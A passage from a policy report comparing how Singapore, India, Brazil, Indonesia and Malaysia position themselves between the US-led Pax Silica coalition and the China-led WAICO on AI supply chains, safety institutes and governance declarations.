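By early December Singapore had not announced a decision on the WAICO invitation. In the meantime it had moved closer to Washington by signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, a month after the State Department publicly warned about competing visions. Singapore's position on WAICO still counts as open, but accepting would probably strain its relations with Washington more now than in September.

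### Why Washington wanted Singapore

Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country among the seven founders of Pax Silica, and the Philippines is the only one to have joined since. *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) quotes Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, who called the country the kind of "trusted node" the United States wanted, with credible regulators, capital markets, good logistics and advanced data centres. Singapore's chip industry dates from 1968, when the American company National Semiconductor opened a plant there, and now accounts for about a tenth of world production.

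Industry cannot be the whole explanation, because Malaysia also has chip factories and data centres and was left out. Anant Shivraj of Boston Consulting Group told Ang that the region's other countries still lacked infrastructure and that their talent was dispersed. Durante expected the next members to be countries that combined useful industries with a willingness to follow Washington's priorities on economic security. Singapore had already shown that willingness, which seems the better explanation for its inclusion. But neither Shivraj nor Durante speaks for the State Department, which has not published its criteria.

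The benefits for Singapore are easier to see. Atreyi Kankanhalli, a computing professor at the same university, mentioned a part in US discussions about joint ventures in chips, some protection against supply shocks, and access to the latest technology. Singapore imports nearly everything its data centres need, so protection against supply shocks matters a lot.

The government gave a plain account of joining. It sent a senior civil servant, Chng Kai Fong, to the founding summit, and MDDI (2025) stressed that he attended at the invitation of the United States and that the declaration was non-binding. In January 2026 Louis Chua, another member of parliament, asked what Singapore was contributing, which companies were involved and what targets the government had set. The reply, published by MDDI (2026), gave none of these details. A hedging government has good reason to play down a membership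 that its other partner dislikes, but the coalition was only a month old and there may have been nothing to report.

### Chip controls the day after signing

On 16 November 2026, the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to the country. The rule also covers Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) quotes the department's reason, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that companies might pass the chips on or let Chinese customers use them in overseas data centres. The same rule therefore applies to Singapore, a founding member of the American coalition, and to three founders of the Chinese-led organisation.

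Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded the next day that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it would act against companies that used the country to get round them and could help American officials carry out checks. Singapore had helped with such checks before, including in June 2025, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a data-centre company based there.

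Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Wong was more concerned about that 1%, on which local companies and data centres depend, than about chips whose sales are only booked in Singapore. On the day he spoke, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the American under secretary who oversees export controls, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access".

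Two weeks later Pax Silica's Jacob Helberg said he was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation and wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026). Membership may have made the conversation friendlier, but Singapore still received no exemption from the licence rule.

The episode weakens the optimistic account of Singapore's position in Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). Tran describes a policy of "selective alignment", in which Singapore works with different powers on separate tasks and avoids commitments that would be hard to reverse. Tran argues that this is easier for Singapore than for South Korea because Singapore can adapt its strengths in data infrastructure, cybersecurity and standards for many partners, whereas South Korea's chip factories limit its options.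 But the large data centres that Tran counts among Singapore's assets belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft and need American chips, so Singapore still depends on the United States for its most important hardware, even if it is flexible on standards.

On supply, then, Singapore clearly leans toward the United States. Its main sign of hedging is that it has not answered China's invitation. This fits Haacke's doubt about whether Singapore hedges at all.

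### The institute, its tools and the frameworks

Singapore's safety work is more substantial than Kazakhstan's. In 2024 the government designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as the national AI safety institute. It counts as a funded institution in the grades used earlier, and it has led much of the international network's joint testing. It has also run a competition in which people try to make models misbehave, described in Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*.

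Much of the remaining work falls to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the sector. Its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework, first issued in 2019, tells companies how to manage the risks of AI systems they use. Tran reports that the government has updated the framework repeatedly and that industry groups have adopted it as a template. Tran attributes the interest to outsiders' reliance on audits, certificates and records of company testing, since they cannot see how a large model reaches its outputs. A country with a reputation for honest administration can supply these without building a frontier model.

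IMDA also developed AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their own systems. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST finished matching AI Verify's checks to the parts of NIST's risk framework, so a company that follows one can see how much of the other it has already covered. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes such interoperability as a priority for both governments. Singapore has since tried to make tests of generative AI more uniform, and VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing* reports workshops there for policymakers, standards bodies and companies.

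These tools mainly serve businesses that deploy AI. They can show whether a bank's chatbot leaks customer data, for example, but they were not designed to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute is responsible for that kind of testing.

### Separate talks with Washington and Beijing

Beyond the dialogues Teo mentioned in September, Singapore and the United States have a Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue, which began in Washington in October 2023. At the second meeting, in July 2024, the American side included the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Second U.S.–Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue*, 2024). In November 2023 the two countries also ran a week-long course on the digital economy, including AI, for 26 officials from Southeast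 Asian countries and the ASEAN Secretariat.

Far less is public about the Digital Policy Dialogue with China. Teo gave parliament no agenda or results for it, so it is unclear whether the two governments have discussed frontier safety there. The published record of cooperation is much fuller on the American side than Teo's even-handed pairing suggests, though governments do not always publish what they discuss with Beijing.

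Singaporean ministers take their safety proposals to audiences interested in China. At the FutureChina Global Forum in September 2026, Tan Kiat How, Teo's deputy, argued that countries with different regulations could agree on evaluation, incident reporting and communication. Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that Tan presented such agreement as a way to prevent reckless competition. The United States and China could do all three without adopting each other's laws.

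### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known attempt to bring the two sides together is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a meeting of scientists in April 2025. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the host's account on the OECD's AI policy site, describes it as the shared priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. The lead authors included Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark from American institutions; Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report.

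The authors sorted safety research into three areas:

- Assessment: measuring what a model can do and how much harm could follow, for instance by testing whether it makes a would-be attacker more capable.
- Development: building systems that do what their designers intend, and checking that they do.
- Control: monitoring systems after release and stepping in when they go wrong.

They chose this arrangement so that each layer might catch what the previous one missed. For example, a test before release may overlook a dangerous ability, but monitoring could still reveal that people are misusing it.

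Scientists met in Singapore again in May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a revised version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with contributors from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. This area includes patching vulnerable software faster and responding to incidents.

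The American and Chinese sides were both well represented in 2026. The steering committee included all five American- and Chinese-based lead authors from the first report, as well as Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Contributors included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei.

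Governments took part more unevenly. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes contributed, as did two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to China's industry ministry. The United States took part through its professors and companies, but nobody on the list represents the American government's testing institute.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and interruptibility (being able to stop it while it is running). For each principle, the contributors compared governance frameworks from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU and described what companies already do. The report is more practical than the 2025 text, and a company could use it without waiting for further research.

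The contributors addressed subjects that are awkward for one side. They want developers of open-weight models, where Chinese companies lead, to test before release what harm someone could do by retraining the model. They also want better ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems inside frontier companies, which matters most for the American laboratories. But both are research priorities, and no company promised to do either.

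### Brokerage or convening

American and Chinese participants accepted the same text in the Consensus, but a contributor's name on a research agenda is a weaker commitment than a government's signature. Bengio and colleagues state that the Consensus is "not a policy document". They argue that agreeing on research priorities serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost", which explains why rivals could agree and also why their agreement reveals little about what they would give up for safety.

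The table shows who takes part in Singapore's main AI arrangements.

| Arrangement | From the United States | From China | What Singapore has committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations | Government | Nobody | Non-binding signatures |
| Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue | Government | Nobody | Regular talks |
| Digital Policy Dialogue | Nobody | Government | Regular talks |
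| Testing network | Government institute | Nobody | A funded institute |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers and companies | Researchers, companies and a state research body | Hosting |

Americans and Chinese both take part only in the last of these, where neither government has taken on any obligation. Singapore has been a successful convener, and the second meeting produced a more useful text than the first. But there is no clear example yet of the two powers changing a rule, a testing method or a budget because of Singapore's work, which would be brokerage in a stronger sense.

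In autumn 2026 Singapore began to ask for more than research. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that governments should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", and called for rigorous testing before deployment. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore had joined more than 20 countries and the EU that week in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. The signatories want binding international oversight of frontier models by governments instead of self-regulation by companies. At a leaders' meeting on 28 October, Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

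These are positions on safety in Kuik's sense, and they differ from the Trump administration's dislike of regulation. Singapore took them while remaining in Pax Silica, which is better evidence of independence than its silence on WAICO. However, Singapore is not among the nine signatories of the 2026 Paris Declaration listed by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, even though the declaration covers incident reporting and independent evaluation. It is unknown whether France invited Singapore to sign, so its position on the declaration also counts as open.

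No Singaporean statute requires a developer to submit a frontier model to the national institute before release, so testing there of the kind Balakrishnan called for at the UN would depend on the developer's consent. Even if American and Chinese experts agreed on a test, a model that failed it could still be sold in Singapore. Bengio and colleagues identify the same weakness more generally, arguing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents but that developers need "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to use them.

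The government may prefer it this way. A strict national law could drive away companies that Singapore wants to attract, and might make both powers less comfortable with Singapore as a host. Teo has suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, and that no country can manage AI safety alone (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). For a small state, waiting for common rules is understandable. Until they exist, though, Wong's reporting scheme would depend on what companies chose to disclose, unless Singapore first made reporting compulsory at home.

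## India: summit host, American partner and absent from the Chinese organisation

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 20 February 2026, the last scheduled day of the AI summit it was hosting in New Delhi. The next day it published a summit declaration that both the United States and China had endorsed. In July it stayed out of WAICO, and in September it hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and several WAICO founders. Like Singapore, India has moved closer to the United States on supply chains, but its position on WAICO has been clearer than Singapore's.

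### Multi-alignment, hedging and non-alignment

Indian diplomats and scholars often call this policy multi-alignment, which means joining groups on several sides and working with each power where their interests overlap. During the Cold War, India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members refused to join either the American or the Soviet bloc. India now discusses AI with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, and meets China and Russia in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO).

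Unlike a hedging state, a multi-aligned state does not have to pursue offsetting policies. India can work with Washington on chips without seeking a matching arrangement with Beijing, and it may end up much closer to one power than the other. It also has a disputed border with China, where soldiers on both sides died in 2020, so some of its cooperation with the United States looks like balancing. Lim and Cooper's definition would probably exclude India for that reason.

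Tran also separates India from the hedgers. Of the three countries in that study, only South Korea practises "delay and hedging", while India's strategy is "normative intermediation", which means changing what other governments think the problem is. Tran's main example is the 2023 G20 summit, where India, as host, moved the discussion from precaution and security toward development and inclusion. Tran argues that once such a framing catches on, powerful states have to adopt it to keep their legitimacy. The AI summit was a good test of that claim, because India set the agenda and both superpowers signed the result.

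### Joining Pax Silica

India did not take part in the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025, and some Indian commentators worried that it had missed a chance to shape chip supply chains. In January, the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that India would be invited, according to Bhandari's commentary for Carnegie India, *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026). India signed a month later, sooner than Bhandari had expected.

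Joining the coalition was part of a wider repair of relations with the United States. The two governments had quarrelled over India's purchases of Russian oil (Fortune, 2026) and had announced a joint statement on a trade deal only two weeks before the signing. *India and the United States* (Raja Mohan, 2026) describes joining Pax Silica as a way to renew technology ties after the turbulence of 2025. India's foreign ministry called it a milestone in the relationship (News On AIR, *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone*, 2026).

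India also needs American hardware. Bhandari points out that the cheap computing India offers researchers and companies runs on Nvidia's and Google's processors. India has less to offer in return at the most advanced levels of the supply chain, though its companies are among the world's ten largest suppliers of some data-centre power equipment.

Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against a "crippling dependence" on the United States. If India excluded Chinese suppliers from its AI systems, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Indian companies may prefer cheap Chinese hardware, whatever their government wants. India is hedging only in Chatham House's procurement sense, because it is protecting itself against dependence on its own partner.

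On the same day, India and the United States signed a second document, the AI Opportunity Partnership, which IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* describes as a bilateral addendum to the Pax Silica Declaration. It deals more directly with rules. In the text published by Kerala Kaumudi, the two governments pledge to promote regulation that favours innovation. They want to move beyond "the paralysis of fear" and believe that a significant risk for the free world is "the failure to lead" AI, not its advancement.

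The partnership is the clearest sign that India leans toward Washington on regulation as well as supply. India has only signed it, and the wording closely follows the Trump administration's own. But India chose to publish it during a summit in a series that began as a response to catastrophic risk, one day before releasing the summit's main declaration.

### What India wanted from the summit

India's government wanted the summit to address the spread of AI to poorer countries. Only one of the seven themes it chose concerned trustworthy AI, and the motto was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, Time, 2026) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, welcomed this emphasis and said that no credible Western summit would have used such a motto.

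One reasonable argument for the emphasis is that a government has little reason to put controlling frontier systems first if its citizens cannot afford AI or speak languages the models handle badly. Nidhi Singh (2026), a Carnegie fellow, argues that the summit established development outcomes as a legitimate basis for global cooperation on AI, rather than something to consider only after safety.

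India also wanted investment. It expected more than $200 billion over two years, much of it for data centres, and American technology companies announced new projects during the week. *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the international advisory firm DGA Group, reports that the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion respectively. As host, India therefore had little incentive to confront the companies or the American government over regulation.

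The summit's company pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, shows the change in priorities. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI voluntarily promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI at work, and to improve and test their models in more languages. The language promise has some value for safety, because safeguards often work less well outside English. But unlike the commitments companies made at Seoul, the pledge contains no risk thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model.

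### What happened to the language on severe risk

An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2026) said that the New Delhi Declaration took a cautious tone on dangers such as devastating new pathogens, but the declaration does not mention pathogens or any other specific danger. No public account shows that India removed a passage about catastrophic harm, and India may never have proposed one.

DGA Group reports that the Trusted AI Commons was first proposed as an "AI Safety Commons". The draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February already uses the new name, so negotiators had removed the word "safety" at least nine days before the leaders met. DGA Group believes that outside pressure softened some provisions, but does not say who applied it. The United States is the most likely source, given its objections in Paris, but this is an inference.

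The original name suggests that "safety" was at first acceptable in the talks. Indian ministers also spoke about risk in general terms. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, told the summit that governments "must also find collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. He did not propose common tests or limits. At side events, experts discussed biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but DGA Group found these subjects largely absent from the leaders' public discussions.

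The evidence best supports the view that India set an agenda with little room for severe risk and then accepted weaker wording to keep the signatures. Nobody has shown that it led the effort to weaken the text.

### How both superpowers came to sign

White House official Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still endorsed the declaration, which did not contradict his statement because its terms were voluntary. Brookings (2026) concluded that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while opposing formal global institutions. The United States also left New Delhi with two agreements it valued more, Pax Silica and the bilateral partnership.

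China's reasons for signing are harder to establish, because it has given no public explanation and was almost absent from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. But the declaration suits several of its positions. It supports wider access to AI for developing countries, respect for sovereignty, and open-source applications, a field in which Chinese developers are strong. Refusing to sign would also have been awkward, because China was about to found an organisation with similar aims.

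India also delayed publication by a day to collect as many signatures as possible. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critical research group, told AFP that American support showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". That is a little too strong, since governments can support access to computing for reasons of their own. But Kak is right that wide agreement required few concessions, and the two superpowers could sign without settling any disagreement about safety.

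The outcome only partly supports Tran's theory. Both powers accepted a text about development, as Tran would predict. But "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, does not appear in the declaration. Kratsios also redefined the popular idea of AI sovereignty as owning and using the best available technology, which in practice meant American technology. India chose the summit's subject, but the United States had considerable influence over what governments could say about it.

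### Outside WAICO, in the chair of BRICS

India had decided to stay out of the Chinese organisation long before Pax Silica existed. Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*, written shortly before the SCO's 2025 summit in Tianjin, reports that officials planned to support a statement welcoming WAICO without joining it. One unnamed official called the response "calibrated". Another said India could press for international norms from outside.

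The State Department's public warning about competing visions came more than a year later, so it cannot have been the original cause of India's decision. Indian commentators suggest that the reasons were security concerns and tension with Beijing. According to an opinion article in The Week (2026), India declined to join and was the only one of the five original BRICS members to stay out. No minister appears to have publicly refused or given an official reason. By the test used for the other countries, India's position is still open, though much closer to a refusal than Singapore's promise to consider an invitation.

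The article in The Week warns that India could lose influence over global rules by isolating itself. The risk is real if WAICO starts to write standards that developing countries adopt, but it looks small at present because India has other ways to reach the same governments. Xi Jinping has said that WAICO should work with BRICS, which India chaired throughout 2026. BRICS works by consensus, so India has a say in how the group deals with WAICO without taking on any obligation to it. The BRICS leaders' declaration in September presented AI largely as an opportunity for growth, in keeping with the theme of India's February summit.

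India has also promoted the United Nations as the proper forum for AI governance. Nine days before the WAICO signing, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva that governance should preserve human oversight and prevent misuse. Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that he insisted on holding the dialogue at the UN and called it a "deciding forum". That position is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's rejection of global governance. India thus sides with the United States on light regulation, but agrees with China and most developing countries that the UN should be central.

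In September, Singapore and more than 20 other countries called for binding oversight of frontier models. That month, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, instead warned that AI must not create new divides and urged developing countries to raise their concerns through their existing platforms, according to Outlook India's *'Need Greater Inclusion'* (2026).

### The safety institute and the choice not to legislate

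Vaishnaw announced India's AI safety institute in January 2025. It has a hub-and-spoke structure, with a small government hub coordinating work at universities, research institutes and companies. This spreads the work across existing experts and costs little, but makes it harder to assemble one team with the equipment and security clearance to test a frontier model before release.

The institute belongs to the safety programme of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main plan for AI. In 2024 the cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees for the mission over five years and assigned roughly 205 million rupees ($2.5 million), about 0.2% of the total, to safe and trusted AI. That is less than Singapore's institute receives in a single year. The amount is only a rough guide to the institute's resources, because the programme also pays for other work and the government may have added money since.

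Early projects under the programme dealt with deepfake detection, bias and tools for finding security weaknesses in language models. All are useful in a country with hundreds of millions of internet users, but only the last is close to frontier safety. It is unclear whether the institute has tested any leading model for dangerous capabilities. There is no record of India taking part in the international network's joint exercises, even though they covered Hindi and Telugu.

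The AI Governance Guidelines, which India's technology ministry published in November 2025, also give the institute a role. A cross-government group would coordinate policy, an expert committee would advise it, and the institute would supply research and testing. The guidelines recommend a national database of AI incidents. They also list loss of control among the risks of AI, so Indian officials had considered that risk three months before a summit declaration that omitted it.

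The guidelines advise against a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing laws, such as those on information technology, data protection and consumer protection, to be amended where gaps appear. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". This approach lets ministries respond to harms as they arise without setting fixed rules for a technology that changes every few months. Its weakness is that existing laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, while frontier models are tested to find dangers before release.

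India does make binding rules when it sees an urgent problem. On 10 February 2026 it announced rules that require platforms to take down unlawful deepfakes within three hours and require labels on AI-generated content. The lawyer Pavan Duggal told DW that the labelling rules address only a narrow part of the problem and that India urgently needs a comprehensive law. India's binding rules concern synthetic media, and its highest commitment on severe risk is a small funded institute.

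### A wider circle or a weaker agenda

Supporters can point to the number of states that took part. The summit was the first in the series in a developing country and drew more than 20 heads of government and 60 ministers. Bhutan, Fiji and Mozambique endorsed the declaration after signing none of the earlier ones. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research unit, credits the summit with moving the conversation away from "a handful of elite capitals" but faults the declaration for ignoring the new UN bodies. Any future rule on frontier AI will have more legitimacy if these governments have taken part in the discussion.

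But the newcomers joined a discussion of AI in general, and none has since entered the testing network. The Trusted AI Commons could eventually give them practical tools, but it had not opened to the public when the summit ended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and asked countries to build on them with binding laws. India has not done so for frontier models.

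There is stronger evidence that India moved safety off the official agenda. Brookings describes a shift from safety toward adoption and development, and DGA Group found no concrete progress on standards or evaluations apart from the Commons. The Indian government itself announced the weaker company pledge.

This shift was already plain in the 2025 Paris statement, so India did not begin it, and the United States would probably have refused anything stronger in New Delhi. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Time that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that other countries have hardly any leverage over it. If he is right, a firmer stance from India might have produced a better text with fewer signatures but changed little about how companies build their models. India could still have used its position as host to keep severe risk under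 discussion, for example by making it a separate theme or repeating the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds, but there is no sign that it tried.

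## Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia: founders of the Chinese-led organisation

Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia made the opposite choice to India. All three helped to found WAICO in July 2026, and none has signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Their choice could reflect alignment with China, but the test for alignment requires a government to have refused to join Pax Silica, and none of the three is known to have done so. A government might also have joined WAICO to insure itself against the United States, or to gain training and a say in the rules.

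### What the signatures amount to

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs names Indonesia's minister among the signatories but mentions neither Brazil nor Malaysia. Forum Macao, a body that China set up for cooperation with Portuguese-speaking countries, confirms Brazil's signature in *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). The evidence for Malaysia consists of press reports, which agree with one another.

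*Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists 28 of the 29 founders. The missing one is evidently Pakistan, which the Chinese ministry names. The official announcements left open whether Qatar and Kenya had joined. Qatar is not on the full list, so Kazakhstan is still the only country known to have joined both bodies. Kenya is on the list, which shows that a government can belong to both the international testing network and WAICO, though it is too early to tell how well that works.

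China became the first country to ratify the agreement in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had therefore signed but not ratified it by then, and each could quietly delay ratification if Washington objected.

### Indonesia: a founder that is still talking to Washington

President Prabowo Subianto told the cabinet on 13 July that Indonesia should sign, Antara News reported, and Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed three days later. Airlangga argued that Indonesia "needs to be directly involved" in global AI governance and wanted WAICO to help close the gap between rich and poor countries. The deputy communications minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, stressed technology transfer. Neither Airlangga nor Angga presented membership as choosing China over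 the United States.

China has promised 5,000 training places over five years, along with centres for applying AI in Southeast Asia, Latin America and other regions. If China divided the places equally among the 37 known signatories, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a ministry build a small specialist team, but it would make little difference to a workforce as large as Indonesia's.

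The day after the signing, Airlangga told reporters in Shanghai that Indonesia "remains involved" in Pax Silica. Antara News' *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the two schemes are "not necessarily at odds", because they have different priorities. He called AI a neutral and non-political tool. On the same trip he told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that AI was becoming the next chapter in Indonesia's cooperation with China (*AI becomes next chapter for Indonesia-China cooperation*, 2026). That remark is weak evidence of alignment, since a visiting minister had little room to say anything else to his hosts.

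Indonesia has also made a firmer commitment to the United States than joining talks. On 19 February 2026 the two countries signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Under Article 3, Indonesia will not impose discriminatory digital services taxes on American companies and will make digital trade easier, including cross-border data flows. Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*, adds that Indonesia must consult the United States before entering any digital trade agreement that could jeopardise American interests.

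Indonesia could reasonably argue that this clause does not cover WAICO, whose official summaries concern cooperation and governance, not trade. There is no public sign that Indonesia consulted the United States first. The clause still gives the United States an established way to object if WAICO later makes rules on data or digital services. Analysts also warned Yuniar that membership could limit Indonesia's access to American models and proprietary technology.

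Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have faced no clear penalty for joining WAICO. The American chip-licensing rule of November 2026 covers all three, but it also covers Singapore and Thailand, which are outside the organisation, so it does not look like a punishment for joining.

Indonesia is the clearest hedger of the three. It has joined the Chinese-led organisation while keeping open the option of joining the US-led initiative, and it has a trade agreement with the United States as a fallback. Its position is nearly the reverse of Singapore's.

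### Brazil: less dependence on American suppliers

*Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (Farinelli, 2026) reports that Brazil's foreign ministry said WAICO stands for beneficial, safe, ethical and trustworthy uses of AI. *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (Xinhua, 2026) describes the government as refusing more broadly to depend on any single technological model, "ya sea chino u occidental" (whether Chinese or Western). Brazil also intends to keep engaging with every initiative that helps it build digital sovereignty. This description is probably fair, because Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, had no obvious reason to exaggerate Brazil's distance from China.

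The actions of Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister of management and innovation in public services, illustrate the policy. She attended the WAICO signing. According to a press digest by GEDES (2025), a Brazilian research group, she had warned at a literary festival in Paraty a year earlier, on 31 July 2025, that Brazil was vulnerable, as the government planned to rely less on foreign cloud services. American companies lead the cloud market, and the United States had sanctioned a Brazilian Supreme Court judge the day before Dweck spoke.

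Dweck's ministry also has an American partner, the state of California. The *California Brazil Declaration of Intentions* (Government of California, 2025) sets out plans to cooperate on AI for environmental sustainability and more effective public services. It is a statement of intent, and California cannot issue chip licences or represent the federal government. There is no sign of talks between Brazil and Pax Silica.

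Brazil's agreements with China are more substantial:

- In May 2025 the two governments signed a memorandum that covers data sets, joint training of large models and a dialogue on security risks, according to Forum Macao's *Agreements between Brazil and China seek AI and digital economy cooperation* (2025).
- In April 2026 the science ministry and the federal data-processing service made an agreement with the Chinese company iFlytek to develop AI for the state (Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity* (2026)).
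- In August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced a partnership with Huawei and iFlytek to expand national supercomputing and build Portuguese-language models. The machines will be in the state of Rio de Janeiro (Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026)).

Brazil's August partnership with Huawei and iFlytek was a bolder step than signing the WAICO agreement, because the United States had placed both companies under export restrictions in 2019. The partnership came a month after the signing, but the cooperation had started well over a year before, so WAICO membership did not cause Brazil's turn to Chinese suppliers. Membership may have made the next deal easier.

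Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, told Xinhua that Brazil should ally more closely with China but needs its own strategy and computing infrastructure, or it could replace one dependence with another. Sorabh Bajaj, an Indian academic, similarly warns in Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026) of "algorithmic lock-in" for poorer countries unless members obtain open-weight models, real technology transfers and rights over their data.

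Brazil is best described as insuring itself against its existing dependence on the United States. Its new public projects lean toward China. It would be aligned with China on supply if it also turned away from American suppliers, but so far it has only tried to rely on them less.

### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's most important decision on AI safety is up to its own legislature. The Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and places heavier duties on others. Unlike many risk-based proposals, the Senate's text also has separate rules for general-purpose systems.

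Under those rules, a developer whose general-purpose system poses a systemic risk would have to document its tests and the remaining risks before putting the system on the Brazilian market. This requirement would go further than any of the four summit declarations, because a regulator could enforce it. The rules would not require an outside body to repeat the tests, and they would not stop a developer from releasing a model simply because the tests went badly.

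There is no good evidence that the bill has become law, and the Chamber can change or remove the duties. For now it is a proposal, which ranks below even a signature in this report's grading. If it passes with these duties intact, Brazil will have a stronger safety commitment than Indonesia, Malaysia or India, whatever it does in WAICO.

### The BRICS statement

Brazil's interest in a larger voice for developing countries predates WAICO. At the Paris summit in February 2025, its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, asked for an inclusive process that involved the UN and properly represented developing countries. O Mundo Diplomático reports that he thought AI could seriously harm democracies if a few actors controlled it without restraint.

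Brazil chaired BRICS that year. In June the group's science ministers signed a declaration that favoured sharing infrastructure and making AI work in more languages, according to Souto, who covered the meeting for the Brazilian chairmanship. In July the group's leaders met in Rio de Janeiro and adopted a separate statement on AI governance. They wanted the UN at the centre of global AI governance, more access and training for developing countries, and respect for each state's own laws.

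The leaders' statement is mainly about who should make the rules for AI. It treats safety as a general aim, in language about managing risks and building trust. It is not binding and does not set a test that a frontier model must pass.

Support for the statement does not show that a country sides with China. Victor's *Brazilian and Chinese researchers discuss cooperation and ethical boundaries in AI* lists the 11 BRICS members, which include Brazil and Indonesia but also India and the UAE, both now in Pax Silica. Malaysia is only a partner country. The statement also fits poorly with WAICO, since WAICO is a Shanghai-based organisation and not the UN.

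China opened a centre in Shanghai in July 2024 for BRICS cooperation on AI, Brasil de Fato notes. Brazil could therefore already work with Chinese experts without WAICO. Joining WAICO gave it a founder's place in an organisation that might one day write standards.

### Malaysia: neutral in words, connected to both

Malaysia needs Chinese training less than most WAICO members do. Starr cites an International Monetary Fund report that ranks it fourth for net exports of AI-related hardware, behind Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand. American cloud companies have also invested heavily in Malaysian data centres. Those facilities need American chips, and in July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting them. Three months later it signed a trade agreement with the United States that included a duty to consult on digital trade pacts, much like Indonesia's.

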